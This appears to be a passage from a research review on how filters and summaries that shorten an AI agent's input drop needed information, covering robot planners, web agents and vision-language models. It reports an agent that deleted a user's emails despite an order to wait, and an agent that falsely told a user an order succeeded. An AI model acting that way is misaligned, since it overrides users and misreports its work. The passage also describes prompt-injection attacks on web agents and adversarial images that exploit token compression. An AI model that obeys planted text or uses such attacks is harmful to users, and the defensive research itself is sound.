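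Their completeness guarantee holds because every score is above 0 and γᴺ shrinks toward 0, so some round includes every object. If the planner always finds a plan when one exists, the whole procedure does too, however poor the network's scores are. LENS has no such guarantee, because it stops after a few rounds and GPT-4o's selection need not grow to cover the scene.

The guarantee leaves several things out:

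- It sets no time limit. In the experiments, any problem that took more than 120 seconds counted as a failure.
- It covers only objects in the original problem. Silver and colleagues leave settings where the robot doesn't know all the objects in advance to future work.
- It covers only harms that the problem describes. A plan counts as a solution if its actions are possible and it reaches the goal. If nobody wrote down that the glass must stay upright, a plan that tips it over passes the check.
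- When actions have random outcomes, the program estimates by sampling whether a plan succeeds often enough, so it can miss a rare disaster.

Within those limits, the method worked well. In a simulated kitchen with 1,003 objects, a robot arm had to move a can to a stove and then to a sink without hitting other cans. The planner alone solved none of the test problems in time, but with the filter it solved them all in about two seconds each. The network gave high scores to the cans around the target, the stove and the sink, although those cans were not named in the goal. But in a puzzle where a car's tires can go flat at random, the filter cut average planning time from 25 to 4 seconds while raising the failure rate from 1% to 8%.

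In training, the researchers penalized a missed object ten times as heavily as a needless one because needed objects were rare in the training data. This weighting also makes the network cautious about omissions. A designer could set the weight according to the harm an omission would do, which is harder to do with a prompt.

Ray and colleagues' system adds an object back to the planning problem when it blocks a path that would otherwise work. They tested this on a street map with 20 goals and 13 suspicious objects, each of which the robot had to inspect before it could pass. With all 13 objects included from the start, the planner solved 4 of the 20 tasks, all of them with a clear route. When the system added only the objects that blocked a path, it solved 12, including 9 in which the robot had to inspect something on the way. Unlike LENS's failure messages, this feedback identifies the missing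 object, but it finds only objects that get in the robot's way.

### Searching the map of a building

Robots often store the objects in a building as a 3D scene graph, a map that links floors to rooms, rooms to furniture, and furniture to the objects on or inside it. Agia, Jatavallabhula and colleagues note in *TASKOGRAPHY* that even small environments produce graphs with hundreds of objects, which makes planning on the full graph impractical.

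*SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) has a language model search such a graph. GPT-4 starts with only the top level, such as the floors. It can "expand" a floor or room to see what is inside and "contract" it again if nothing there looks useful. Once it judges that it has found everything it needs, it writes a plan using only the parts of the graph still open. A simulator then checks each step against the recorded state of the building and returns messages such as "cannot pick up banana" if the banana is in a closed fridge.

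Rana and colleagues are among the few who scored the selection separately from the task. GPT-4 found a suitable part of the graph in 86.7% of simple searches and 73.3% of complex ones, while people found one every time. It consistently failed at requests such as finding an office without a cabinet, and it also had trouble with counting and distances. These rates can't be converted directly into miss rates, since a search can fail without dropping a needed object, but they show that the selection was a frequent source of error.

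After a failed check, SayPlan's repair loop has GPT-4 revise the plan but, unlike LENS's, keeps the same part of the graph. If the search never opened the room with the only clean mug, no revised plan can include that mug. Plans can also pass the simulator's checks without doing what the user asked. On long tasks, 86.6% of SayPlan's plans were executable but only 73.3% were correct, so at least 13% failed in this way.

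Filters can also prune the links between objects. *CAPruner* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about 3D scenes but don't control a robot. A common method, which keeps only each object's links to its two nearest neighbors, split more than 67% of 707 indoor scenes into disconnected pieces. When the researchers deliberately replaced important links with irrelevant ones, the models' answers became less accurate. A planner could similarly have both a cup and a laptop on its list but not know that one is above the other.

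A scene graph also goes out of date when people move things. In *LookPlanGraph*, Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov (2025) moved objects in half of their simulated tasks after building the graph. Every planner that relied on the old graph, including SayPlan, succeeded less than half the time. Their own system treats remembered objects as unconfirmed until a vision-language model detects them in the robot's camera images. In simulated homes, this raised success to 52% or 60%, depending on the model, compared with 86% or 92% when the simulator supplied the true objects instead. Checking the camera images partly solved the problem of outdated graphs but introduced new omissions, because the vision-language model tended to undercount repeated objects, for example listing three apples when there were eight.

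### Plans that run but do the wrong thing

*OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent comparison, which separates failures that a repair loop could detect from those it would miss. Three systems, all using GPT-4o, attempted the same 150 household tasks. The paper's own system succeeded in 89%, its version of SayPlan in 27%, and DELTA, which also prunes the scene graph, in 13%.

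Many of the older systems' failures were easy to detect because the systems returned no plan. SayPlan returned none for 51 tasks, 44 times because GPT-4o issued an invalid search command. DELTA returned none for 84 tasks. In 61 of these, GPT-4o wrote a planning problem that referred to undeclared objects, mostly rooms, doors and stairs.

A loop that starts only after a timeout or an error code would have missed 16 of OntoPlan's own 17 failures, because in those tasks the plan ran to the end without an error. In 13 of the 16, OntoPlan had chosen the wrong object or place, such as one dining table instead of another. In two it had left out part of the goal, and in one it had dropped an instruction to avoid a corridor.

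The study also tested GPT-4o with the whole scene instead of having it search. It succeeded 87% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the 89% with searching, but used nearly four times as many tokens on the largest scenes. On 29 office tasks, Onishchenko and colleagues similarly found 65% success with the full graph and 62% with the filtered one, which used about half as many tokens. Pruning may therefore mainly save money when a language model reads the scene. Liao and colleagues' controller and Silver and colleagues' planner needed pruning to finish in time, so there is more reason to accept some omissions there.

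OntoPlan has a feature that makes the planner fail detectably when it would otherwise return a harmful plan. Some tasks include a condition that must hold throughout, such as keeping the home office door closed while opening all the others. The system adds a flag to the planning problem that any violating action switches on, and the planner may only return plans that leave it off. A rule against tipping the wine glass could work the same way, provided the planner's model records that pushing the glass can tip it. The rule must also reach the planner. In the corridor task, GPT-4o left the restriction out when it translated the instruction, so the system added no flag.

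## Experiments and incidents with software agents that read filtered text

A web agent that reads a page as text can press a button only if it receives the line describing that button. Kerboua and colleagues ran the main study of using a language model to choose which lines the agent receives. In their system, FocusAgent, a small model selects lines from the page's accessibility tree at every step, and a larger model acts on them. They measured task success and attack success. They did not report a miss rate, but they traced some failed tasks to particular missing lines.

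### What filtering a web page costs

The researchers ran 330 tasks from the WorkArena benchmark, with at most 15 steps each. These are routine tasks in business software, such as ordering a laptop or filtering a list of users. They also ran 381 of the tasks in a second benchmark, WebArena, which uses working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and other sites. Each of those tasks was limited to 30 steps. The filters removed between 50% and 63% of the page text on average.

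| Acting model | Filter | WorkArena success | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 53.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | 52.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | none | 27.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4.1-mini | 33.9% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5-mini | 38.2% | 21.8% |

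With GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, the two stronger acting models lost 2 to 5 points on each benchmark. Each of these four losses could be due to chance, but all four go in the same direction. The weakest acting model gained 7 to 11 points on WorkArena, probably because long pages confused it more. All of these models are old now, and a current agent may gain less from a shorter page.

Part of the reason to filter is money. If the filter costs C_S per token and the acting model C_L, and the filter passes on a share α of the page, filtering saves money when

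C_S + αC_L < C_L, or α < 1 − C_S/C_L

At the study's prices of $0.40 per million tokens for the filter and $2 for the agent, the filter has to remove at least 20% of the text to break even. With GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, the cost of the WorkArena tests fell from $55.60 to $45.10, but an average step took 10.1 seconds instead of 2.5. The filter accounted for all of the added time.

An agent's success depends on which lines a filter removes, not just how many. With GPT-4.1 acting on WorkArena, the small model Qwen3-8B removed 60% of the text and the agent's success rate was 43.9%. GPT-5-mini removed 61%, and the success rate was 53.2% (an appendix gives 51.8%). The share of text removed is therefore a poor measure of a filter's safety.

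### Failures behind a small average loss

The change in average success also understates how many task outcomes changed. With GPT-4.1-mini filtering for GPT-4.1, success on WorkArena fell by 2.1 points, or about seven tasks. But Kerboua and colleagues list 15 tasks that only the unfiltered agent completed, so the filtered agent must have completed about eight that the unfiltered one failed. With Claude, 18 tasks went from success to failure and about five went the other way. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs.

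In 28 of the 33 lost tasks, the agent ran out of steps, often because it was stuck in a loop of clicking, waiting and scrolling. One task was to order an iPad mini with a certain color and storage size. The page showed those options only after a click on a "Preview" button, and the filter had removed the button's line. The agent scrolled up and down looking for the options, and 11 of its 15 actions were repeats. The unfiltered agent got out of such situations in three to nine steps.

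The other five lost tasks ended with the agent stopping too early or giving a wrong result, which can be harder to notice than running out of steps. In one, the agent ordered a laptop and told the user it had succeeded, although the confirmation page named a different product. The mismatch appeared in the filter's reasoning, but only after the agent had sent its message. In another, the agent saw an empty list and concluded that its search conditions had worked, but it had never saved them. Kerboua and colleagues attribute these errors to the agent's reliance on superficial signs of success, so filtering may have contributed to them without being the only cause.

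### Which lines a filter tends to drop

Kerboua and colleagues compared their filter with two older ways of selecting text. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with a query, and embedding search scores it by similarity of meaning. The query was the task goal plus the agent's past actions. When these methods used short passages and removed a little over half of the page, the agent completed between 42.4% and 45.8% of WorkArena tasks, compared with 53.6% when it read everything. The researchers think both methods dropped text the agent needed to understand the page, because the goal never mentioned it. With passages twice as long, BM25 removed only 32% of the page and success returned to 53.3%.

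The language model filter depended less on the goal's wording, but it left out information needed for four WorkArena tasks that asked for the highest or lowest value in a chart. The values were in text labels attached to images, which the filter rated as less relevant than menus and links. Without the filter, Claude read the answer off the page and finished each task in one step. With it, Claude spent all 15 steps visiting other pages and never found the value. GPT-4.1 did not fail in this way on the same kind of task, which suggests that the harm from an omission depends on how the acting model responds to a page that seems to lack the answer.

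A line's position can matter too. The crudest filter in the study cut off every page after 5,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1's success fell to 44.5% on WorkArena and 29.1% on WebArena. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that language models make poor use of relevant information in the middle of a long text. A filter has to read the whole page, so it may have the same weakness. Kerboua and colleagues did not test this by moving a needed line up or down a page. They also did not test whether the filter prefers lines that repeat words from the goal, or text written by a machine, when the content is otherwise the same.

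### How much the wording of the prompt matters

The filter's standard prompt tells it to keep any line it is unsure about. Kerboua and colleagues compared this "soft" prompt with an "aggressive" one, which tells the filter to discard irrelevant lines without hesitation, and a "neutral" one, which only asks for the relevant lines. GPT-4.1 completed 52.6% of 114 tasks from WebArena's forum site, called Reddit, with the soft prompt, 47.8% with the aggressive one and 39.5% with the neutral one.

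The 13-point difference between the soft and neutral prompts is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The 5-point difference between the soft and aggressive prompts could easily be chance. Surprisingly, the neutral prompt did worst even though it removed less text than the aggressive one (59% against 64%). The researchers conclude that a prompt should spell out what to do in cases of doubt. The wording made little difference on WorkArena.

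The standard filter also has no record of what the agent has already done. When the researchers added the agent's past actions and reasoning to the soft prompt, success on the forum tasks fell to 45.6%. They suspect that the larger model's reasoning confused the smaller one, though this difference too could be chance. But without that history, the filter can't use the fact that the agent has just scrolled down five times to pick out the button that would end the loop.

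In another test, the filter reduced each irrelevant line to a stub containing only the element's identifier and its role, such as "button". Success on WorkArena was 53.9%, compared with 51.5% when the filter deleted the lines completely and 53.6% without a filter. These differences could be due to chance. With stubs, the filter removed only 22% of the text instead of 51%, which barely covered the cost of running it. But an agent that sees a stub knows that an element is there and can click on it.

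### Removing an attack along with the way past it

Kerboua and colleagues also tested the filter as a defense against prompt injection, using 114 forum tasks and DoomArena, a framework for testing attacks. In a banner attack, the page contains an image whose hidden description tells the agent to visit the attacker's address before doing anything else. A pop-up attack puts similar text in a window that covers the page. Either attack succeeds if the agent tries to go to that address.

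The third attack, goal diversion, is meant to be harder for a filter to recognize. Many WebArena tasks are built from templates, so two tasks may differ only in a name or a number. The attack uses a banner that gives the agent a new goal from the same template as its real one. The planted text then resembles the real goal much more closely than an order to visit a strange address does.

For these tests, the filter's prompt included a warning about attacks and an instruction to remove malicious content. The printed version leaves out the rule about keeping doubtful lines. The table shows GPT-4.1's results, with the attack success rate first and task success second.

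| Attack | No defense | Warning to the agent only | Filter with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 51.8% | – / 50.9% | – / 51.8% |
| Banner | 32.4% / 34.8% | 32.1% / 39.2% | 0.9% / 42.1% |
| Pop-up | 90.4% / 0% | 73.4% / 0.8% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Goal diversion | 66.4% / 5.3% | 44.7% / 33.6% | 0.9% / 47.4% |

The filter reduced the success rate of all three attacks to about 1%. With the filter, the agent completed nearly as many tasks under goal diversion as it did without an attack, but almost none under the pop-up attack.

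The difference lies in what remains after the filter deletes the attacker's text. A banner takes up space but doesn't stop the agent from using the rest of the page. A pop-up blocks every click on the elements beneath it until someone closes it. The attacker had put the planted instructions inside the close button, and the filter could only keep or delete the whole line, so correctly removing the attack text also meant omitting a button the agent needed. The agent then read a version of the page that didn't show the pop-up, clicked on links that the pop-up still blocked, and could not find out why they didn't respond.

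This result would satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working. GPT-4.1 already completed no tasks under the pop-up attack without a defense, so the filter did not create the problem. The filter did make things worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could often deal with the pop-up if it could see it. When Claude received a warning and the full page, it completed 20.2% of its tasks and no pop-up attack succeeded. With the filter, it completed 1.8% and 0.9% of attacks succeeded.

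Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing the planted text from an element before passing it on. The stubs from their earlier test would do something similar by showing the agent a button with no label. The researchers tested the stubs only on pages without attacks, so it is unknown whether an agent would click an unlabeled button to find out what it does.

A guard model reads the page and, unlike the filter, stops the run when it detects an attack. It blocked every attack, but the agent completed no tasks under attack because each run ended. False alarms also lowered GPT-4.1's success on clean pages from 51.8% to 46.5%. The filter did not lower success on clean pages, and it let the agent continue working under two of the three attacks.

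The few banner attacks that got past the filter mostly occurred on pages that contained little else. Sometimes the agent opened an address that did not exist and got a "404 Not Found" page. In the printed example, that page contains a heading, a link to the home page, a few empty elements and two images whose descriptions are long blocks of the attacker's text. In other cases the agent opened an image, and the whole page was one element filled with the attack. The filter has to pick relevant lines, and such pages contain few harmless ones. It could return only the link to the home page, or nothing, but its prompt also includes an instruction to extract enough information for the task.

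None of these attacks was optimized against the filter. The banner and pop-up texts were fixed in advance and addressed to the acting agent. Goal diversion did test the filter's tendency to keep text that resembles the goal, but a program chose the substitute task at random and did not try other wordings when one failed. The rates near 1% therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the filter. They don't measure how well the filter would work against someone who could run a copy of it and revise the text until the filter kept it.

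### Learning what to keep from demonstrations

Before general models were cheap enough to filter every page, researchers trained small models to do it. *Selective Perception* (Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues, 2023) introduced BLINDER, which selects facts for a language model that plays the dungeon game NetHack or arranges objects with a robot. A program first describes the scene in short statements, 30 to 40 for NetHack or 90 for the robot, and BLINDER then builds a short description from them.

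It learns from about 25 demonstrations in each setting. The reward for a description X, given a task τ, is the probability that the acting model, after reading X, would choose the same action a* as the expert:

R(X, τ) = P(a* | X, τ)

A small language model learns to predict this reward. When the system runs, it starts with an empty description, adds the statement that raises the predicted reward most, and repeats this until no statement raises it further. Suppose the expert's next move is east, toward some stairs. With an empty description, the acting model moves east with probability 0.15. After it reads "You see a stairs down very near east", the probability rises to 0.5. If no other statement would raise it above 0.5, the description ends there.

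This procedure keeps whatever helps the actor copy the expert, so it may leave out a hazard. In one NetHack example, the task is to drink a potion and walk to the stairs. BLINDER's description gave the position of the stairs, the character's 20 flint stones, the time and a constitution score. A general-purpose model's summary mentioned nearby lava, which BLINDER left out. The potion in this type of task lets the character float over lava, and an expert drinks it before walking. The expert makes the same moves whether or not the description mentions the lava, so mentioning it may not increase the reward. An actor that walked before drinking would get no warning about the lava.

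In the revised version of their paper, Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues (2024) report that BLINDER shortened the actor's input by 87% on NetHack and 99% on the robot task. Compared with the full list of statements, it raised the success rate by 158% and 54% respectively. With GPT-3.5 as the actor, the gain on NetHack was smaller. The actor succeeded 47% of the time with the full list, 67% with BLINDER's selection and 91% with a summary by GPT-3.5, a general model. On the robot task, it succeeded 57% of the time with BLINDER's selection, 44% with the GPT-3.5 summary and 37% with the full list. Neither version of the paper reports how often the selection left out something dangerous.

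*Improving LLM-based Autonomous Web Agents with Filtering* (Guo, Koh and Li, 2026) directly measures omissions from web pages. The study was published in September 2026 but first completed in 2023, so its models are very old. Guo, Koh and Li trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to act as the filter, using recordings of people using websites. For each page, the element the person used next counted as relevant and every other element as irrelevant. The filter then ranked the elements of a new page and passed the top half to the agent.

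On WebArena, the filter kept the correct next element 63% of the time. If a task took five steps and could be completed in only one way, and the misses were independent, the agent would have every element it needed in about 10% of attempts (0.63⁵). Real pages often offer a second route, so the effect on success should be milder.

The filter's effect on task success depended on the agent. LLaMA-2-70B, which could read only 4,000 tokens at a time, rose from a 1.97% success rate to 2.96%. GPT-3.5, which could read four times as much, fell from 6.65% to 5.84%. The benchmark had 812 tasks, so these changes are a gain of about eight tasks and a loss of about seven, and neither is strong evidence. Guo and colleagues say the filter probably hurt GPT-3.5 by removing some elements it needed and by breaking up the layout of the page outline. Since an agent can ignore an irrelevant element but cannot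 restore a missing one, they suggest training the filter to omit as few needed elements as possible, even if it lets more irrelevant ones through.

They do not discuss another problem with their training labels. The labels count only the "Buy" button as relevant, even though a person may read a price, a delivery date or a warning before clicking it. A filter that learned these labels perfectly would show the agent the button and hide information that could be a reason not to click it.

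### Summarizing what has already happened

A long task also produces a long history, and many agents have a language model shorten it. Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *State Design Matters* with open models ranging from small to large. The agent read either its full history or a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the same model rewrote after every step. Scores run from 0 to 1.

Summaries raised scores in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 0.81 to 0.98 and DeepSeek-R1-14B's from 0.46 to 0.70. The best next move depends only on where the disks are now, so a summary that gives their positions leaves out nothing needed to choose it. The theory of state abstraction also predicts no loss in this case.

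Results were mixed in Messenger, a game in which the agent must fetch and deliver a message while avoiding an enemy. With the summary, DeepSeek-R1-14B improved from 0.53 to a perfect 1.00, but several other models did worse. Some summaries listed a scientist, a ship and a robot as nearby but left out their distances. The agent needs to know which is closest because it has to avoid one of them.

In BabyAI, a set of grid navigation tasks, weaker models sometimes wrote false summaries. A summary could falsely state that the agent had picked up an object, and the agent then stopped because it treated the task as finished. On the door-opening task, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded in eight of ten runs with the full history and four of ten with a summary. These are too few runs to rule out chance.

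Wong and colleagues then separated the summarizer's errors from the effect of having less to read. In Tower of Hanoi, they replaced the model's summary with a correct one taken from the game itself:

| Acting model | Full history | Model's summary | Correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

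For the first two models, the difference between the second and third columns estimates how much errors in the summary lowered scores. With five runs per condition, DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. LLaVA-Phi3 scored zero even with a correct summary, so even a filter that makes no errors can leave a weak agent worse off. The same test could be useful for other filters wherever a simulator can provide the correct selection.

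### Summaries compared with deleting old output

A language model's summary may be unnecessary. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared it with observation masking, a simple rule that requires no judgment of relevance. In coding agents, about 84% of the text in an average turn is tool output, such as file contents or test results. Observation masking keeps the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces every tool output older than the last ten turns with a note such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." In the other condition, a language model summarized 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten intact.

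They tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The table gives the share that each agent solved.

| Acting model | Full history | Old output masked | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
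| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

In most rows the three methods did about equally well, and both ways of shortening the history usually cut costs by around half. In the last row, success fell by four points with masking and nine with summaries. Both drops were significant in the paper's own test, an exception to its general conclusion that neither method significantly reduces success.

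Masking has some safety advantages that these scores do not measure. A program does the deleting, so masking cannot introduce a false statement. The note shows the agent where something is missing, and the agent can tell from its earlier commands, which are kept, how to get it back, usually by opening the file or running the test again. Masking can still leave the agent with outdated information, and Lindenbauer and colleagues point out that the agent may keep reading the old contents of a file after changing it.

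Summaries also made some agents work longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking, and Qwen3-Coder's runs were 13% longer with summaries. The researchers suspect that a summary obscures the signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. They did not check whether the summaries left those signs out, and with Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead.

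A setting that works for one agent may fail with another. When the researchers moved the ten-turn rule to a different coding agent, OpenHands, success dropped sharply, and they had to extend the window to 58 turns to match the summaries. They think this happened because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in its history, so repeated errors can fill a ten-turn window and push out everything useful. The test used only 50 problems, but the result is a reason to retest a filter whenever the agent changes.

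All of these experiments measured whether the agent solved the problem, but none tested whether it still obeyed a restriction in the history, such as an order not to delete anything, after the history had been shortened.

### An instruction lost in an inbox

A widely reported incident in February 2026 appears to have involved such a restriction. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had given an email account to OpenClaw, an AI agent that performs tasks on a user's computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down.

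The explanation comes from Yue, who wrote that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to Yue. Windows Central describes a screenshot in which the agent acknowledged breaking the instruction, but an acknowledgment written afterwards is not evidence of the cause. To confirm the explanation, someone would have to check whether the instruction was missing from the summary the agent was working from.

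Yue mentioned that a leftover instruction to "be proactive" might also have contributed. Before the incident, Yue had searched the agent's configuration files and deleted these instructions, but was not sure of having found them all. Such an instruction could have made the agent more likely to act once the order to wait was gone, or even while that order was still there.

Accounts also differ on the damage. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database says that it "attempted to delete" them. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a Mobile World Congress audience that the agent had "deleted her entire inbox".

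Yue's explanation is plausible because Salle and colleagues found that a first summary loses about one in three rules against cheating. It would also explain why the same workflow ran for weeks on a small test inbox without any warning of the problem, which Yue said led to overconfidence. If that inbox never filled the context window, the agent never had to summarize anything, so no amount of testing on it could have revealed the fault.

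One way to prevent this kind of loss is to keep instructions out of the text that the model summarizes. Both methods that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested keep the user's first message in the agent's input word for word. That might not have protected Yue's request, which began "check this inbox too". The wording suggests that the request came partway through a session, where a system that protects only the first message would have summarized it.

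## Attacks aimed at the filter

In the inbox incident, the agent lost its instruction by accident. An attacker who knows that a model filters what an agent sees can try to cause such a loss on purpose. The attacker may also try to get something harmful past the filter or take over the filter's own instructions.

| Goal | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a relevant item | a robot's filter drops a wine glass from its list | a way to change how the filter judges the glass, or to fill a limited list with other things |
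| Promote a harmful item | a planted banner survives page filtering | content that the filter rates as relevant |
| Take over the filter's instructions | text on a page tells the filter which lines to keep | a filter that reads the attacker's text as language |

An attacker who can only post a review or leave an object on a robot's table has to guess how the filter will react. With a copy of the filter, or of an open model inside it, the attacker can test many variants in private and use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. The state-adversarial model leaves out this difference, because its attacker can pick any observation from a permitted set.

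A filter is also easier to attack if it chooses only once. Several robot filters decide what to keep based on the first camera image, then reuse that decision. An attacker would need to influence only that image, and could remove the misleading object before anyone looked for the cause.

### How a model ranks and discards parts of an image

The best measurements of such attacks come from inside vision-language models, where a step called visual token compression drops parts of an image to save time. The model divides the image into small patches and turns each into a visual token, a list of numbers that it processes alongside the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, makes 576 tokens per image.

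Visual tokens can make up around 80% of the input, and the computation needed for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the input's length. Keeping a fifth of the visual tokens would shorten such an input to 36% of its original length and reduce the computation for attention in the layers that follow to about 13% of what it would otherwise be.

A common method ranks the tokens by the attention that the question pays to them. The score of visual token j is

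sⱼ = (1/|R|) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

where R is a set of text tokens (often only the last one), i runs over R, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from text token i to visual token j. The program keeps the highest-scoring share r and deletes the rest. At r = 0.2, it keeps 116 of LLaVA's 576 tokens. Other compressors rank tokens inside the vision encoder, before the question plays any role, and some merge low-ranked tokens instead of deleting them.

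Suppose five tokens show a cable on the floor, and a model is asked whether the floor is clear. If a small change to the image moves those tokens from around rank 100 to around rank 130, the uncompressed model's later layers can still use them, but the compressed model has permanently discarded them and may answer "yes".

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* by adding random noise to images. The noise lowered the accuracy of compressed models more than that of uncompressed ones, and the difference grew as the models kept fewer tokens. The researchers then gave a compressed model the noisy image but forced it to keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean one. This restored most of the lost accuracy, so the noise had lowered accuracy mainly by changing how the model ranked the tokens.

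### Attacks on the ranking

The Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) changes only the patches that the model ranks lowest. It adjusts these patches until they rank above the important ones, and erases the little information they held. The important patches keep their original pixels, so a model that receives every token can usually still answer.

This version requires full access to the model and its compression settings, and it may change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range. Across three models and three sets of image questions, compressed models lost 56.6% of their accuracy on average, while uncompressed models kept 92.0% of theirs. The most extreme result came from Qwen2.5-VL, on questions about whether an object is in the picture:

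| Tokens kept | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| all | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| one fifth | 82.0% | 6.1% |

Heavier compression made the attack stronger. On attacked images, LLaVA answered 60.5% of the yes-or-no object questions correctly when it kept half of its tokens. When it kept a tenth, it answered 15.9% correctly, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some systems compress more when they are busy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that an image could therefore pass a test on an idle system but cause a failure under load, and that an engineer who later reran it without compression would find nothing wrong.

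### When the attacker does not know the settings

A second version of CAA works without access to the target model. The attacker builds the image on a different model and targets a range of layers where compression might occur. Because models differ in which patches they rank as least important, the attack adds a border covering about 30% of the patches around the picture and raises the border's rank on every model. The border's pixels can take any value, while those in the picture change by at most 16/255.

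Under attack, the models kept a share of their accuracy that was 30 percentage points lower with compression than without it, averaged over the tested model pairs and compression settings. For the full-access attack, the gap was 47.6 points. The uncompressed models also lost more accuracy than before, keeping only 81% to 89% of it. An attacker could upload an image with such a border to a website, but could not easily put a frame around everything a robot's camera records.

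Two studies from September 2026 assume an intermediate level of access: the attacker has the target's vision encoder but not its language model, the question, the compressor or the number of tokens kept. This is realistic when a product uses a public encoder. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called CIRA, which is designed to reverse the encoder's entire token ranking while preserving the content of the tokens it pushes down. It changes pixel values by at most 4/255.

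An image counted as a compression-specific failure if the model answered correctly on the clean version both with and without compression, but got the attacked version wrong only under compression. On LLaVA-1.5, this happened in 20.35% of cases on average, across three sets of questions, four compressors and four token limits. The average rose from 12.0% with 192 tokens to 28.8% with 32. When the model kept every token, the attack turned only 6.9% of correct answers into errors.

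In the same study, the researchers tested directly whether the choice of tokens causes the errors. They took images from an older attack that caused errors only under compression, left them unchanged, and swapped 7.5% of the individually kept tokens for discarded ones. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the errors, while swaps that favored tokens supporting the right answer corrected 42.0%. This is good evidence that the selection matters, but the targeted swaps are not a usable defense because they require knowing the answer.

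*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen et al., 2026) describes the other attack, FATA. It changes each pixel by at most 2/255 to lower the attention to the 64 highest-ranked tokens while keeping their content close to the original. LLaVA-1.5 kept 96.3% of its accuracy on attacked images without compression. Of the images it answered correctly in all the other conditions, it got 22.1% wrong when they were both attacked and compressed.

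That 22.1% probably overstates what the attack itself contributes. When Yan and colleagues removed the part of the attack that lowers attention and kept only the part that preserves content, 14.5% of the images still led to errors. A compressed model's answers may be fragile under almost any small change. FATA also caused errors on newer models, at rates of 46.4% for Qwen3.5-9B and 40.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. Those tests used versions of the attack adapted to the model or the task, and the models kept as little as one eighteenth of their tokens.

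The figures from these studies are not directly comparable because the pixel limits and measures differ. When Li and colleagues retested CAA with a pixel limit of 4/255 instead of 32/255, its compression-specific failure rate on LLaVA was only 3.24%. On Qwen3-VL, however, CAA beat CIRA on all three question sets when the compressor was FastV, which ranks tokens inside the language model.

Compression can also greatly reduce accuracy without an attacker. Qwen3-VL correctly answered 88.6% of questions about text in clean images when it used all its tokens, but an average of 40.6% when a compressor called VisionZip reduced them. For a system that loses half its accuracy this way, compression is a more urgent problem than adversarial pixels.

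### Defending the ranking

One defense is to remove suspicious patches before the model ranks them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that masking the highest-ranked patches removed most of the attack's effect but also lowered compressed accuracy on clean images from 84% to 66%, since those patches usually contain the answer. Masking random patches lowered clean accuracy only slightly, but it raised accuracy on attacked images only from 34% to 40%.

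Li and colleagues had more success with a method that ranks the tokens in four copies of the image, three of them shifted by seven pixels, and averages the ranks. Important patches tend to stay important after a small shift, while most of the patches promoted by the attack rank highly in only one copy. With VisionZip, this cut compression-specific failures from 18.2% to 3.4%. When the attacker could optimize against all four copies at once, failures rose again to 12.7%, so testing only the original attack would have made the defense look nearly complete.

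Detecting attacked images is also difficult. Yan and colleagues set three detectors so that each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images. They caught 2.4%, 13.4% and 49.7% of the images FATA produced.

### From token ranking to separate filters

A separate filter, such as GPT-4o choosing objects for a robot, is usually easier to inspect than token compression. It tends to produce object names or page lines that a person can read and a program can log, whereas a list of kept tokens means little to anyone. Its choices also pass through several tools, and an attacker may not be able to compute gradients through all of them. But a language model that filters text can mistake planted content for an instruction, a risk that token ranking avoids because it doesn't follow instructions.

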